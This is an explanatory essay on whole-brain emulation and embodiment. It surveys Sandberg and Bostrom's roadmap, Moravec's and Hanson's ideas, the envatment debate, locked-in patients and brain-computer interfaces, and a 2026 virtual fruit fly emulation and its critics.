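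1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve the brain chemically, slice it and image the slices. The workshop's consensus was that this would take a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The scan supplies the shape and wiring of the cells, and it destroys the brain.
2. **Translate.** Software removes distortions from the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its connections and estimates how it responds to signals. The result is a database describing one person's brain.
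3. **Simulate the brain.** Computers apply the rules to the database, so that the model's state changes as the brain's would have.
4. **Simulate a body.** This software turns outgoing nerve signals into movements, sends sensations back and keeps track of such things as blood sugar.
5. **Simulate an environment.** This gives the body something to see, hear and push against.

Uploading assumes that a brain can be emulated without reproducing the detail below some scale, much as a programmer can emulate an old computer without simulating its electric currents. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such scale.

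In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom think a brain model could run for a short time with little or no body, but they expect a human mind to need both a body and communication over longer periods. They cite a 1966 finding that people deprived of sensation or movement seem to develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. They distinguish an "adequate" body, which would provide enough of the right signals for the upload to function and act, from a "convincing" one, which would feel nearly or exactly like the original. Early uploads would need only an adequate body.

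Simulating even a convincing body and surroundings would take far less computing power than simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a body with realistic muscles would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and surroundings that satisfy all the senses several times that. A fairly simple model of a human brain would take 10¹⁸, and one that included the electrical properties of each part of a neuron would take 10²².

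To work on the real pump, the upload could control a robot instead. The body software would then only have to translate between nerve signals and the robot's sensors and motors.

A scan of the brain alone would lose some of the repairer's physical skill, because the spinal cord also learns. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a standard cord might adapt to the new brain, but that this could take months of subjective time, during which the body would be more or less paralysed. The upload might still read the pump's telemetry and advise a technician during those months, if it had some way to communicate. Scanning the person's own cord would avoid much of the problem and add little work, since the cord has only about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

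### From remote bodies to no body

Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) describes a gradual route to the same result. It begins with telepresence, in which a person wears a harness that transmits their movements to a distant robot and returns what the robot sees, hears and touches. For most practical purposes, he writes, the person inhabits the robot's body. If a computer simulation replaces the robot, the person inhabits a virtual body.

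In Moravec's story, people come to spend most of their time in such bodies. As their original bodies weaken, they connect their nerves directly to the electronics and discard the harness, along with most of their flesh. Only a brain in a vat remains, operating rented robots or simulated bodies. As the brain fails, electronic parts replace it bit by bit until the whole mind runs on a machine.

Throughout this story, the person experiences having a body, and Moravec thinks a human mind couldn't do without that experience. He claims that people begin to hallucinate after twelve hours floating in a dark, silent tank, because the mind turns up its sensitivity in search of a signal, like a television tuned to an empty channel. An upload could exist without a physical body, but it would therefore need at least the illusion of one.

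The evidence from sensory deprivation is less clear than this suggests, because expectation probably accounts for some of the effects. In 1964 the psychologists Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe left volunteers in an ordinary lighted room for four hours. Those who had first signed an alarming release form and been shown a panic button reported or displayed many of the typical effects of sensory deprivation. On the other hand, a person in an isolation tank still has a heartbeat, a breath and a stomach. An upload with no body model would lose these too, and no human has ever been in that condition.

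Moravec also thought that a simulated body would put uploads at a disadvantage. He guessed that a human mind might take up 10¹⁵ bits of storage, and that simulating its body and surroundings might take a thousand times more. An artificial mind could do without these, as a chess program does without a picture of the board. Among such minds, an upload would be like someone in a heavy diving suit among dolphins, because it would have to turn every piece of data into something it could see or touch. It would face economic pressure to remove first the body simulation and then its human ways of thinking, until nothing human was left.

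His storage estimate and Sandberg and Bostrom's computing estimate measure different things, but they suggest opposite conclusions about whether the body would be a burden. The answer also depends on the upload's job. An upload that traded data all day might benefit from losing its sense of having hands, but the repairer's upload would lose some of its useful abilities, such as imagining whether a hand and a wrench would fit behind the casing.

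### Whether the vat would have to be a body

Moravec says little about the machinery that keeps the brain in the vat alive. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, examined what that machinery would have to do and concluded that it would amount to a substitute body.

They begin with the blood supply. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Its needs change from moment to moment, and blood flow increases wherever neurons become more active. The brain also helps regulate its own supply by triggering the release of hormones that raise blood sugar. A pump with a fixed setting would therefore fail. The vat would have to respond to every part of the brain at once, and the brain would have to be able to control the vat.

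The senses present a similar problem, because a device that fed images to the optic nerve would have to change them with every eye movement the brain commanded. The body also helps control movement. Researchers who modelled how the sea slug *Aplysia* feeds found that its muscles are partly independent of its nervous system, and that good performance comes from the two working together.

Cosmelli and Thompson therefore argue that the brain and vat must together form a system that regulates the flow of matter and energy through itself and controls its own sensing and movement in the outside world. Their working hypothesis is that consciousness depends on such a whole living system and not on the brain alone, which is a version of the constitutive claim about embodiment.

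A critic can accept all the biology and still reject this hypothesis, because something can be necessary for a process without being part of it. Hanna's *Minding the Body* quotes such an argument from the philosopher Andy Clark. If conscious experience requires very fast processing, and the body lets only slower signals through to the brain, then those signals can drive the experience but can't be part of it. Cosmelli and Thompson answer the general objection by arguing that brain and body affect each other so densely that nobody yet knows where to draw the line.

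The builders of a working upload don't have to settle whether the body's contribution is a cause of thinking or a part of it, because they have to supply it either way. They need to know how much of a body is enough, which depends on how one interprets the two requirements.

A simulation could meet the requirements if they are read as a demand for the right connections. The simulated body would need organs and hormones as well as arms and eyes, and the brain model would have to regulate and respond to them. Stapleton argues in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that an artificial system would need an internal physiology to think as we do. A video-game character with a human brain model attached would not meet this requirement. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan includes some body chemistry. They estimate that the body contains 2,000 to 2,500 small chemical compounds, whose levels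 mostly change no faster than once a second, and consider modelling them simple compared with modelling the brain.

If taken literally, the requirements rule out every virtual body. A simulated stomach regulates no real matter or energy, and the upload would keep running however badly its simulated body ate, as long as someone supplied its computer with electricity. A robot that had to find its own power and maintain its own parts would come closer to meeting the requirements, though it would still not be alive.

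The two readings have different consequences for what an upload can do. If a simulation gave an accurate brain model the same signals and chemical changes as a living body would, the upload would make the same decisions, even if Cosmelli and Thompson were right that it had no experiences. But if the simulation left out something that affects the brain, the upload would behave differently. A repairer's upload that never felt tired or uneasy might overlook risks that the repairer would notice.

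### People who act through narrow channels

Some people already manage with almost no control over their bodies. In December 1995 a stroke left Jean-Dominique Bauby, editor of the French magazine *Elle*, able to move little except his left eyelid. An assistant recited the alphabet, starting with the most common letters, and he blinked at the one he wanted. He dictated a book this way, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, at about one word every two minutes. Bauby had locked-in syndrome. Patients with the condition are conscious, and if the damage is confined to the brainstem, they can usually think much as they did before.

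Brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into text, speech or movement, have since made communication much faster for some paralysed people.

| Channel | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Blinking at recited letters (Bauby, 1996) | about half a word a minute |
| Raising or lowering a tone with brain signals, after losing control of the eyes (2022) | about one letter a minute |
| Imagining handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute |
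| Trying to speak (two studies, 2023) | 62 and 78 words a minute |
| Trying to speak, with far fewer errors (2024) | about 32 words a minute |
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 words a minute |

The two systems from 2023 got about one word in four wrong, while the slower one from 2024 got more than 97% right. Even the lower speeds are less restrictive than they look, because human behaviour of all kinds conveys only about ten bits of information a second, according to a 2024 estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. By their method, text at 60 words a minute conveys about five bits a second.

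Interfaces can also let people act through robots. In 2012, a woman who had been paralysed by a stroke nearly 15 years earlier used brain signals to make a robot arm lift a bottle of coffee to her lips. In a 2021 study, a paralysed man who controlled a robot arm the same way took about 20 seconds to pick up an object and move it. He took about ten seconds when electrodes in his brain gave him a sense of touch from the robot's fingers. An upload operating a robot at the wellhead would probably also benefit from touch, and its engineers could send the signal directly to the brain model without surgery.

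These cases are good evidence that an adult can lose nearly all movement without losing competence. They also show how much a person can do with very limited communication when others are willing to help. Bauby could produce a book by blinking because an assistant wrote down the letters and a publisher printed them. The man who spelled one letter a minute could ask for particular foods, but someone else had to cook them.

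The comparison has limits. Like the person behind an upload, these people grew up with working bodies, but unlike an upload, they still have bodies. Their hearts and hormones continue to affect their brains, and most of them can see and hear, so only their output is narrow. Some effects of paralysis on the mind may also be easy to miss. In 2010 Francesca Pistoia and colleagues found that locked-in patients were worse than healthy people at recognising negative emotions in faces. This was perhaps because they could no longer mimic the expressions, although brain damage could also explain it. A software mind that was never human differs even more from these patients, since it never had a childhood with a body.

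Bauby also kept his legal identity, so he could sell his book. The repairer's upload would remember owning a van and holding a licence, but a court might decide that both had belonged to someone who was now dead. If the original repairer survived the scan, the upload's claim to them would be weaker. Sandberg and Bostrom treat being able to do a person's job and being the same person as separate standards of success. An upload could meet the first by diagnosing pumps as well as the repairer did, but still lack the legal authority to sign for a spare part.

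### A fly's brain model in a virtual body

The fastest computers now have roughly the power that the simplest emulation of a human brain would require. In 2022 a supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ operations a second on a standard test. But no one has a scan of a human brain to run, and a wiring diagram is not enough. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986 and still have no complete emulation of it, partly because the map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which reviews progress since the 2008 roadmap, therefore covers recording brain activity as well as mapping and modelling.

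The largest complete map of an adult animal's brain published by 2024 was a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's map into a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, whose effect fades over time, and fires if the total passes a threshold. When the researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the wiring to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed, although they had not programmed this response.

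In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly.

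Eon Systems later gave a more cautious technical account in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The company had combined Shiu's brain model with an existing physical simulation of a fly's body, which has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in the model's sensory neurons. It then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Two of them steer, for example, and another sets the walking speed. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies' movements, then compute the leg movements.

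Eon Systems' engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the controllers. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The model does not simulate hunger or learning, and its visual system hardly influenced what the fly did. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* adds that the virtual fly cannot fly. Andregg explained that the team could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body that went with the brain.

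Other researchers soon showed that a walking virtual fly proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a simulation of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked, although worms have no legs. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that any random network attached to the body the way Eon had done it might also make the fly walk.

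The worm experiment differs somewhat from Eon's. The Transmitter reports that both teams used deep reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, but Eon's account describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand. Those links also start from neurons with known roles in real flies. Still, Eon has not shown that a scrambled wiring diagram would do worse under the same conditions, which would settle Turaga's doubt. Shiu conceded that the virtual fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

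The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objects that a body able to walk by itself can hide the brain model's mistakes. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the foundation suggests testing whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. It also argues that an upload would have to preserve an individual's memories, whereas the fly model is generic.

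Shiu's model had already produced the basic feeding and grooming responses without a body. The video's new result is therefore that a simplified brain model can select actions for a body that can already perform them. With such a body, a human upload could walk on its first day, without months of practice. But relying on the body's software would preserve less of the person's own skill. If that software also controlled how hard to turn a wrench, the upload's past experience as a repairer would hardly matter.

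### A mind too fast for its arms

If computing power is scarce, Sandberg and Bostrom expect early uploads to run more slowly than living brains, which would make it hard for them to deal with the physical world in real time. To an upload running at a hundredth of human speed, a wrench that took half a second to fall would seem to hit the floor in five milliseconds.

Fast uploads would have the opposite problem. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one, a one-second arm movement would seem to last nearly 17 minutes. The 13 weeks that Dutton waited for its new pumps would feel like about 250 years. Distance would also become more of an obstacle, as Moravec pointed out, because signals can't travel faster than light. A signal takes at least 15 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to a robot 1,500 kilometres away and back, which the fast mind would experience as 15 seconds.

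The faster an upload ran, the closer together its computers would have to be, because signals take time to travel between them. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the computers running an upload at human speed could be up to 300 kilometres apart without adding to the delays already in a brain. At 1,000 times human speed, the limit would be 300 metres.

An upload could avoid tedious waits by changing the speed at which it runs, although this would not make a real robot arm move faster. It could plan a repair in a few seconds of real time, slow down to guide the robot, and pause until the spare part arrived. In a virtual world, it could speed up its body and surroundings together with its mind, using proportionally more computing power.

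Hanson proposed giving faster minds smaller bodies, because small limbs can move more quickly. The reason is a matter of scale. Let L be the length of a body. The force of its muscles or motors depends on their cross-section and so grows as L², while its mass grows as L³. Acceleration is force divided by mass:

a ∝ L² / L³ = 1/L

The distance a limb has to travel is proportional to L, so the time it takes is

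t ∝ √(L / a) ∝ √(L · L) = L

A body a thousandth as long as a human's could make the same gesture in a thousandth of the time. A body less than two millimetres tall would therefore feel normal to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person's.

Gravity would still feel strange. A person takes about 0.6 seconds to fall their own height, while the tiny body would take about 0.02 seconds, which would feel like 19 seconds to its mind. Heat would be a harder problem. Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* describes an upload seven millimetres tall that thinks about 260 times faster than a person and uses 16 watts. It would have to give off roughly 10,000 times as much heat per unit of skin area as a person does, and Hanson suggested it might glow in air or have to live under water to keep cool. The mind could instead run on a nearby computer and control the body by radio.

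Small bodies would suit workshops that build small things, but a town's pump is sized for human workers. Strength grows with the square of body length, so a body a thousandth of a person's height would have a millionth of the strength. If the person could lift 50 kilograms, the small body could lift 50 milligrams, and raising a five-kilogram pump impeller would take 100,000 such bodies. To replace the impeller, a fast upload would do better to slow down and operate a full-sized robot, or to phone a technician.
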